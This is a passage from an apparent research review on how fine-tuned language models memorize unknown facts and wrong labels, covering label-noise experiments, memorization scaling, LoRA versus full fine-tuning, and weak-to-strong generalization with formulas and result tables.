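As the model fitted unknown facts, it got worse at other questions. Across all mixtures and epochs, Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

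accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. Fitting unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown. In that case, accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the last.

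Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of this damage. With half the training facts unknown, accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed at 61.8% from the best epoch to the last, whereas accuracy with the original answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Because the new label goes with unfamiliar questions, the model can learn a rule instead of storing each answer.

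The unknown answers in this experiment were all true, but to the model they resemble random errors because nothing it has learned predicts them. Unlike a label such as "Lyon", they don't displace an answer the model reliably gives. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts but decided against it because these might behave differently from real ones. Their results show that models fit unpredictable answers late in fine-tuning, but don't show how much longer it takes to fit an answer that contradicts a well-known fact. The researchers also tested only one model size.

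### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All three learned the format within a few epochs, then grew less accurate on familiar facts as they learned 8,000 unknown ones. The smallest model's accuracy on held-out facts it had known well fell from 93% to 78%. Accuracy stayed near 96% in a model fine-tuned only on known facts.

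Limited capacity is an unlikely cause. In a further test, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model up to a million invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country, and it learned them all. With about 200 countries to choose from, each fact carries about 7.6 bits, so a million facts take up 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 3 billion bits.

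The names of the made-up places mattered much more than their number. Some were random codes, while others combined pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. A million facts about coded places cost the model at most 4 points of accuracy on real places. A million facts about places with realistic names cost it 39 points. The researchers also tried names with one or two pieces replaced by code, using 10,000 facts of each kind. They measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning:

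| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by

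η × (a term that depends only on the answers) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

where η is the learning rate and the overlap is the dot product of the two internal representations. The neural tangent kernel describes the same kind of interaction.

The calculation also gives a rough rule for when the model forgets an old fact. Let m be the lead of its correct answer over the next best, S the sum of its squared overlaps with all the new facts, and d the number of dimensions in the internal representation. Forgetting becomes less likely as

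m / (η·√(S/d))

increases. The experiments agree about m. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts it had known only unreliably, compared with about 13 points on facts it had known well. Knowledge that a model holds firmly is therefore harder to displace by accident, and would probably be harder to displace with a wrong label too.

The rule also predicts less forgetting in wider models, which have a larger d, if the overlaps stay the same. The two larger models did lose less, ending 11 to 12 points below versions fine-tuned only on known facts, while the smallest ended about 18 points below. However, each model was tested on facts it could reliably recall, so the questions probably differed between models.

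Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reduced this damage by penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had after one epoch of training on known facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, and its final accuracy on familiar ones was 91%, compared with 78% without the penalty. Such a penalty might protect correct answers from unrelated errors in the training set, but it would not stop the model from learning those errors.

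Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to produce their answers in unrelated contexts, according to a finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). Memorizing a wrong answer to one question could therefore cause errors on others, even if that answer isn't part of any pattern in the labels.

### Larger models memorize more of their fine-tuning text

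Several studies have measured how much fine-tuning text models of different sizes can reproduce. The largest range within one family comes from *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on a million short passages. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and if it could not do so before fine-tuning. The share of memorized passages grew as a power of model size:

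share memorized ∝ N^b

The exponent b was 0.43 for computer code, 0.39 for chatbot conversations and 0.83 for web pages. The largest model also memorized 93% to 95% of what the smallest had memorized.

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on much smaller datasets of at most 5,000 examples for up to 8 epochs. On average, Pythia models memorized 12.2% of the examples at 2.8 billion parameters, 16.0% at 6.9 billion and 21.8% at 12 billion. Llama 3 memorized 18.0% at 8 billion parameters and 25.7% at 70 billion.

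Converting both sets of results to the effect of a tenfold increase in size makes them easier to compare. The last two rows use only the smallest and largest model listed for each family, so they are rough:

| Study | Model family | Fine-tuning data | Memorization multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* | Qwen2.5 | Code | 2.7 |
| *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* | Qwen2.5 | Conversations | 2.5 |
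| *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* | Qwen2.5 | Web pages | 6.8 |
| Slack and Al Moubayed | Pythia | Questions, summaries and instructions | About 2.5 |
| Slack and Al Moubayed | Llama 3 | Questions, summaries and instructions | About 1.5 |

Memorization rises with size in every row, though more slowly than the number of parameters. The estimates are imprecise; the one for code could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.2. Slack and Al Moubayed also count as memorized any passage the model completes correctly, even if it could have done so before fine-tuning, so part of the increase they measured may reflect better prediction.

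Fine-tuned language models mostly memorize passages that they learn easily. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* measured how far the loss on each passage fell after one trial gradient step on that passage alone, then compared passages with similar starting losses. In four of the six datasets, the quarter of passages whose loss fell least contained only 1% to 10% of the memorized passages. Memorized passages also tended to share many phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data, so the model trained on parts of them repeatedly, even in a single epoch.

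Two studies seem to conflict over when memorization happens. Slack and Al Moubayed found heavy memorization before models reached their best performance on held-out data, while Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S fitted unknown facts mostly afterward. The difference is probably due to how predictable the material was. A model can partly predict a 20-token continuation from a news summary, so it has less to store than when it must learn the founder of an obscure company. Wrong answers are also hard to predict. Larger models memorize more text, which suggests that they store details more readily, but this trend may overstate how readily they learn answers that contradict what they have already learned.

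Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found a related effect of size when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on worked solutions to math problems. The perplexity of reference solutions to new problems started lower in the larger models but rose faster as training continued, while the accuracy of the models' final answers stayed about the same. The researchers call this over-memorization.

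The proposed cause is that each update makes the training set's solution to a problem more likely and every alternative less likely, including other correct solutions. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity on new problems was about 4.5 times as high after 10 epochs as after 3. Accuracy on similar problems barely changed, but on six other sets of math and science questions it fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. If a training solution were wrong, the same updates would make correct solutions less likely. Perplexity on new problems measures overconfidence, so it is only indirect evidence of how much of the training set a model has memorized.

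Ruan and colleagues also found that larger models did best at lower learning rates. When a study uses one rate at every size, as the Qwen2.5 study of text memorization did, a rate that suits the small models may be too high for the large ones and make them memorize more than they would under their best settings.

### The choice of weights to train

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Prompt tuning leaves the whole model fixed and trains only a few artificial tokens placed before the input.

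Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning methods across four sizes of GPT-2, all trained for 5 epochs on the same Wikipedia text. They tested whether a model's loss reveals which passages it trained on. Their score is the chance that a random training passage has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 0.5 means no detectable memorization and 1 means perfect separation.

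| Parameters | All weights | Output layer only | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 345 million | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 762 million | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When all the weights were trained, memorization rose steeply with model size. The model family, text, number of epochs and other settings were the same, so this is fairly good evidence that larger pretrained models memorize their fine-tuning data faster. With LoRA or prompt tuning, none of the models showed any memorization, whatever their size.

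But LoRA does not always prevent memorization. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it gave a score of 0.79 on the same text. Hou and colleagues suggest that LoRA needs enough trainable parameters to memorize. Their learning rate may also have been too low for LoRA. They used the same rate for every method, whereas Ruan and colleagues trained LoRA at rates at least ten times their rates for full fine-tuning.

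Memorization also depends on which weights are trained. By default, Hou and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they also tried applying it to the projection layers, which transform the model's internal features. Memorization was stronger with the projection layers than with the attention layers, and strongest with both. When Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94%. With LoRA applied throughout the model, it learned about 95%. The fine-tuning method can therefore prevent a large model from storing arbitrary answers despite its capacity, so comparing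 model sizes is informative only if the method is the same.

### Flipped labels in three model families

The fine-tuning experiments described so far used ordinary text, true facts, or invented facts about made-up places. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained pretrained models on wrong labels. One of its tasks was to classify restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative, using 10,000 training reviews and three epochs. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new reviews with correct labels, for different shares of flipped training labels:

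| Model | Parameters | Weights trained | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | All | 91.33% | 90.72% | 88.82% | 75.51% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | LoRA | 94.41% | 90.71% | 81.62% | 57.72% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | LoRA | 94.12% | 91.62% | 95.12% | 85.13% |

The largest model did best with 40% of the labels flipped, but the middle one did worst, so performance did not improve steadily with size. The three models come from different families and differ in design, pretraining data and training settings. Llama-2-7B took about 1,875 gradient steps, five times as many as Qwen2-0.5B, at twice the learning rate. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

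The tuning method made little difference for GPT-2 in the study. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with all its weights trained. This may not hold for larger models, since in Hou and colleagues' experiments the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA was much wider in larger versions of GPT-2.

Chance affected the scores more than the choice of model did. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* repeated the Llama-2-7B run at 40% flips with three other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the data. The four runs scored 27.2%, 83.5%, 85.1% and 95.7%. Such instability is plausible near 50% noise, where correct labels only slightly outnumber wrong ones and a small disturbance can change many answers. The table has one run per entry, so new seeds could easily change the ranking of the models.

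The flipped examples may also have been especially influential ones rather than a random selection. The GPT-2 score of 75.5% matches a version of the experiment in which the researchers deliberately flipped the labels of influential examples. With random flips, GPT-2 scored 82.3%.

Even a reliable ranking would not show which model memorized the most wrong labels, because a model can fit all of its wrong labels and still be accurate on new reviews. Qwen2-0.5B's score is close to the 60% expected of a model that is wrong on new reviews as often as its training labels were wrong. It is also not far from the 50% a model would get by always answering "positive", if the reviews were evenly split between positive and negative.

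Results on the other two tasks differed. In translation from English to French, the researchers replaced some of the French sentences with unrelated ones. With 40% replaced, GPT-2 lost 64% of its score on a standard measure of translation quality, while Qwen2-0.5B lost 5% and Llama-2-7B lost 3%. The two larger models may have lost less because they could already translate to some extent, while GPT-2 scored near zero before fine-tuning and had to learn from the corrupted examples. But in answering questions about a passage, where the wrong answers came from other questions, the larger models lost more than GPT-2 did.

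The paper also summarizes earlier work on BERT, a smaller pretrained language model. A 2022 study found that when BERT was fine-tuned on noisy labels, it first learned the task, then its performance settled, and only then did it memorize the wrong labels. Another study found that BERT performed well despite artificial label noise but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the input. Pretraining seems to delay memorizing isolated errors but protect less against systematic ones.

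None of these experiments compares how well several sizes of one pretrained family fit noisy labels, so they can't settle whether larger pretrained models learn wrong answers sooner. Researchers could test this directly with families such as Pythia and Qwen2.5. They could fine-tune every size with the same method, tune the learning rate for each size, repeat each run with several seeds, and record after each epoch how many of the wrong answers the model gives. They would also need to separate the questions a model could answer before fine-tuning from those it couldn't, because the effect of size may differ between them.

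## What a larger student copies from a weaker model's labels

Researchers who study noisy fine-tuning usually create wrong labels themselves by flipping or swapping correct ones. In practice, many wrong labels are mistakes made by people or models. These mistakes often follow patterns, so a student can repeat them on new inputs without memorizing any particular example. This matters most when nobody can supply better labels, as when people supervise a model on work they can't fully check.

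### GPT-4 trained on a smaller model's labels

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels to make a weak supervisor, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model (the strong student) on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels. The performance gap recovered is

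PGR = (student − supervisor) / (larger model trained on true labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the larger model with true labels 90%, PGR is 50%.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the effect of student size depended on the task:

| Task | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 20% even for very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
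| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for small gaps | PGR falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer (reward modeling) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. Stopping at the step with the highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 in the language tasks. Finding that step requires true labels, and choosing the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the gain. In the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave about a third of that improvement.

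The fall in accuracy suggests that students were learning their supervisors' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of those mistakes on test inputs than smaller students did, despite having more capacity and being trained without early stopping.

### Why both findings can be true

The accuracy finding follows one student over time, while the agreement finding compares students of different sizes after training. For questions with two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so

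accuracy = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − b)

Here w is the supervisor's accuracy, a is how often the student agrees with the supervisor when the supervisor is right, and b is how often it agrees when the supervisor is wrong. In this invented example, w is 70%:

| Student | Agreement where the supervisor is right (a) | Agreement where it is wrong (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, early in training | 90% | 70% | 72% |
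| Small, at the end | 92% | 74% | 72% |
| Large, early in training | 96% | 35% | 87% |
| Large, at the end | 97% | 50% | 83% |

The large student picks up more of the supervisor's mistakes during training and loses 4 points of accuracy. It still ends up agreeing with those mistakes less than the small student does, because it agreed with them much less at the start.

Neither finding measures how closely the student fit the wrong labels it trained on, because both use new inputs. Accuracy fell within the first epoch, before the student had trained on any example twice, which suggests that it was learning patterns in the supervisor's labels rather than memorizing individual errors.

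Agreement is also an imperfect measure of copying, because some questions are hard for both models and the student may make the same mistakes on its own. Suppose the small student in the table would share 65% of the supervisor's mistakes even if it trained on true labels, and the large one would share only 15%. The large student would then have copied more of the mistakes despite agreeing with fewer of them, because the weak labels added 35 points to its agreement and 9 points to the small student's.

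*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* doesn't subtract this baseline from its agreement figures, so they can't show that larger students copy less. PGR includes a related correction because it compares the student with the same model trained on true labels. By that measure, larger students lost a smaller share of their potential advantage in the language tasks but a larger share in chess.

### Errors a student can predict

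Burns and colleagues suspected that pretrained models have trouble fitting one another's mistakes when labels are limited. They tested this by changing the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same.

The simplest test used linear classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal features for a set of science questions. The classifiers that served as supervisors used only some of the features, so a student classifier with more features could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labeled another 13,000 questions.

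| Source of the wrong labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| A classifier with fewer features | Most of the supervisor's mistakes, with little gain in accuracy |
| Random flips at the same rate | The true pattern, with accuracy well above that of the labels |
| A classifier with 300 features, plus random flips | Roughly what the 300-feature classifier had learned before the flips |

The last row combines both kinds of error. The student averaged out the random flips but copied the mistakes it could predict from its features.

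The researchers then fine-tuned whole models on several equally accurate sets of labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes. With random flips, accuracy on new inputs often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's mistakes, students often learned the task first and the mistakes later, much as networks trained from scratch learn shared patterns before isolated errors. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so they could also be quicker to learn a simple error like the one tied to prompt length. However, this test does not compare student sizes.

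In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence.

An extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels, reduced copying in the original tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR in the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the prompt contained the weak label, average PGR with this term was about 5%.

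These tests make the agreement result less reassuring for human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict people's mistakes much better than GPT-4 predicted those of a smaller model.

### What a linear student inherits

Theory makes the distinction between predictable and unpredictable errors more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that learn a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose the true function is f and the supervisor outputs f + e, where e is its error. With unlimited labels and squared loss, the student learns the closest function to f + e that its features can represent. Its average squared error against the truth, called its risk, is

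student's risk = (part of f it can't represent)² + (part of e it can represent)²

Each squared term is an average over inputs. The student does better than its supervisor when the part of e that the student can't represent is larger than the part of f that it can't represent.

Li and Cai illustrate this with two unrelated features, of which the student can use only the first. The part of the true function that depends on the second feature has a squared size of 2. In both cases below, the supervisors have an average risk of 5:

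| Supervisors' error along the first feature | Along the second feature | Supervisors' risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

In the first case, most of the supervisors' error lies along a feature the student can't use, so the student outperforms them. In the second, the student inherits most of their error and performs worse than they do. The supervisors' overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases.

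A larger student that can use both features can represent all of f, so the first term of the formula is zero. It can also represent all of e, so its risk is 0 + 5 = 5. This is higher than the smaller student's risk in the first case (3) and lower than its risk in the second (6). In general, an added feature helps when the true function depends on it more strongly than the supervisor's error does.

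A student with enough features to represent everything would therefore copy its supervisor completely if it had unlimited labels. The formula is exact for this kind of linear student. A weight penalty or early stopping adds a term to the formula, and the supervisor's errors can then partly cancel the student's own. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a more gradual version, in which a linear student copies the supervisor's error along directions the student has learned and only a small part of the error along other directions.

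A larger pretrained student may need fewer features than a weaker model to describe the same task. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) assume this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, on the grounds that pretraining has already organized the relevant information. For example, a model that has learned where cows and camels live might need only one feature for "usual background", while a weaker model needs many. Such a student can represent the true function and still have little capacity to fit the supervisor's errors. This could explain why larger pretrained students agree less with their supervisors' mistakes, while larger untrained networks fit random labels more easily.

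Liu, Dong and Lei studied errors that come from misleading patterns, such as judging an animal by its background. If animals in unusual places make up the same share of the weaker model's training data and of the examples it labels, the student always improves on the weaker model once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Results on several image collections improved when the student was retrained on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels.

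Some supervisor errors come from fitting noise, and a student can remove part of these by fitting less closely. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for linear models with a penalty on large weights. A student with a suitable penalty can often outperform a supervisor whose penalty was too small, but a student trained in the same way never outperforms a supervisor whose penalty was at or above its best value. When the student has fewer examples than dimensions, its own penalty must fall within a middle range for it to outperform the supervisor, and sometimes no value works.

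### How much weakly labeled data the student sees

A student also copies less when it has too few labels to learn everything its supervisor does. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that are the same kind of linear model. The student trains until it fits every label, with no regularization penalty. It still outperforms the supervisor if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. It misses much of the true pattern if it has fewer labels, and also copies the supervisor's noise if it has more.

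An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true function has a strong part with a squared size of 10 and a faint part with a squared size of 0.2. The supervisor's squared error is 0.5 along the strong part and 1 along the faint part, for a total of 1.5. If the student learns a share s of the supervisor's output along one of these parts, and the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the true function, its risk along that part is

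(1 − s)² × signal + s² × supervisor's error

Students usually learn strong patterns from fewer labels than faint ones:

| Weak labels | Share of strong part learned | Share of faint part learned | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Intermediate | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Very many | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

The student does best when it has learned nearly all of the strong part, where the supervisor is mostly right, and little of the faint part, where the supervisor is mostly wrong. Stopping training early can produce this result.

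Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more features than their supervisors. Either the number of labels or the student's width can limit what it copies, whichever is scarcer. When labels are scarcer, the student outperforms its supervisor only if the number of labels falls within a bounded range. When width is scarcer, it does so only above a certain width, and more labels help. So even in this simple model, widening a network doesn't always have the same effect on copying.

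Language models show a similar limit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students only on the output probabilities of a smaller language model, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. With an intermediate amount of data, the larger students had a lower loss than their teacher. With much more data, their loss rose back to the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's whole function, including its mistakes, and learns it after seeing enough of the teacher's outputs. This explains why the student's loss ends up matching the teacher's, but not why it is lower with an intermediate amount of data.

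Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a student that learns its own features. Each artificial picture contains two patches with signs of its class and one patch of random background. Some signs are easy to learn, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. The supervisor is a linear network that does no better than chance on pictures with only hard signs. The student, a two-layer ReLU network, can learn to associate tails with the dog class from pictures that show both a face and a tail, which the supervisor usually labels correctly. It can then correctly label pictures that show only tails, including those the supervisor gets wrong.

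When data are scarce, the student fits all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, by memorizing the pictures' backgrounds. It can still classify new pictures almost perfectly unless the dataset is below a certain size, in which case the memorization ruins its predictions. When data are abundant, the student can reach almost zero error on new pictures early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. In experiments, training it further until it fitted every label raised its error to about the supervisor's level.

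The supervisor's guesses may explain this difference. On many pictures with only hard signs, the supervisor's answer depends on a fixed weighted sum of the background. A student trained on few pictures can only memorize these answers one by one, as if the errors were random, but one trained on many pictures may be able to learn the weighted sum and make the same mistakes on new backgrounds.

### Later experiments with different student sizes

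Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, compared students of several sizes in two families of language models. The smallest model in each family labeled multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, and the researchers fine-tuned each student on those labels with LoRA. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets. The second-to-last column is the student's improvement with weak labels as a share of its improvement with true labels. The last column is PGR, calculated from the same scores.

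| Student | Before fine-tuning | With weak labels | With true labels | Share of improvement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 91% | 91% |
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% | 85% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% | 83% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% | 93% |
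| Qwen3 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% | 97% |

In the OLMo2 family, the performance drop from using weak labels instead of true ones grew with student size, from 0.6 points to 4.5 and then 6.5. The Qwen3 family shows no such trend. The OLMo2 supervisor was less accurate, which may explain part of the difference. But with only one supervisor per family, we can't separate the effect of supervisor accuracy from other differences between the models.

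The largest OLMo2 model has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 83%, yet fine-tuning on weak labels raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 7.4 for true labels. Its PGR is high because the model was already far more accurate than its supervisor before fine-tuning, and the metric includes that existing advantage.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used a separate set of questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of the supervisor's answers was right. When they kept only the labels this network rated most reliable, the 13-billion-parameter student reached 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. The student and training method stayed the same, so most of the student's earlier shortfall came from which labels it was trained on.

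In an image experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the stronger of two students gave better answers but lost more accuracy to its supervisor's mistakes, a pattern like the OLMo2 one. An older, weaker classifier with 56.6% accuracy labeled the pictures for both students, and the researchers trained only the students' output layers. The weaker student reached 60.7%, 3 points below its accuracy with true labels. The stronger student reached 64.2%, almost 11 points below its own accuracy with true labels.

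In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on math solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, and Deepseek 67B on math solutions by a 7-billion-parameter one. They also tried filtering the labels by having the smaller model answer each question ten times and keeping only questions where it gave the same answer often enough. In a second stage, the fine-tuned student answered the discarded questions, and the researchers added its most consistent answers to the training set.

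| Student and test | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, filtered labels | PGR, with the student's answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH (harder problems) | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| Deepseek, MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the low results in the first column to overfitting on wrong solutions. Filtering improved every result, which supports the view that wrong solutions hurt performance, but it doesn't show how many of them the students memorized. The study has only one large student per family, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

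The largest PGR values also make small changes in accuracy look large. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels is only about 5.6 points, judging from the scores. Filtering raised the student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%. With 1,319 test questions, the sampling error in one accuracy figure is about 1 point, or nearly 20 points of PGR. Values somewhat above 100% are therefore weak evidence that the weaker model's labels are better than true ones.

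Filtering also removes hard questions. As Shi and colleagues required more consistent answers, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Beyond a certain point, stricter filtering made the students worse because they trained on too few hard problems.

The similarity between student and supervisor matters too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

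similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On questions with two possible answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This is a correlation, so other differences between the tasks may explain it. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A better supervisor may therefore give fewer wrong labels, but a larger share of them may match mistakes the student would make anyway.

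### Fine-tuning a capable model on flawed labels

A student is most likely to repeat a labeler's mistakes on new inputs when it can predict those mistakes from the prompt. For example, a grader may score long answers higher, a labeler may judge code by its comments, or a dataset's prompts may hint at the labeler's opinion. More labels from the same source reinforce such errors. Isolated errors affect predictions on new inputs less when correct labels clearly outnumber them, though a large model can memorize them over repeated epochs.

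Researchers can tell these problems apart by carefully checking a random sample of labels, some from the training set and some from examples held out of training. The training examples show how often the model reproduces the wrong labels it was trained on. The held-out examples show how often it repeats the supervisor's mistakes, compared with before fine-tuning. If enough true labels are available, a better comparison is with the same model fine-tuned on those labels instead.

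| Fit to wrong training labels | Agreement with mistakes on new inputs | Likely cause | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Little changed | The model stored isolated errors | Fewer epochs, or stronger regularization |
| Rising | Rising within the first epoch | The model is learning a pattern in the errors | Correcting the labels that follow the pattern, or stopping earlier |
| Low | High before and after fine-tuning | The model and supervisor share a weakness | Labels from a different kind of supervisor |

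The sample has to contain enough of the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, 500 checked examples include about 100 mistakes, which gives an agreement rate near 50% a standard error of about 5 points. Detecting differences of a few points would take a much larger sample. The checks should also start early, because the performance of Burns and colleagues' students sometimes peaked and began to decline within the first epoch, and agreement with the weak labels was a poor guide to when that happened.

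Unlabeled data can't replace these checks. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the resulting students are all identical, but the true labels differ. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor, and in the other it is worse, so only true labels can distinguish the two situations. The number of true labels needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how the resulting students differ, not on how many features a student has. A modest sample of true labels may therefore be enough to choose supervisors for a very large model, as long as the supervisors are compared by the accuracy of their students.

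A student can also train on true labels alongside the weaker model's. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on ordinary text while also training it to match the predictions of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model predicted held-out text worse than the larger one did when trained alone. With 80% of the weight on the real text and 20% on the smaller model's predictions, the larger model's perplexity on other kinds of text improved by about 3%. When the smaller model had trained on only a tenth as much text, even this 20% weight made perplexity about 3% worse.
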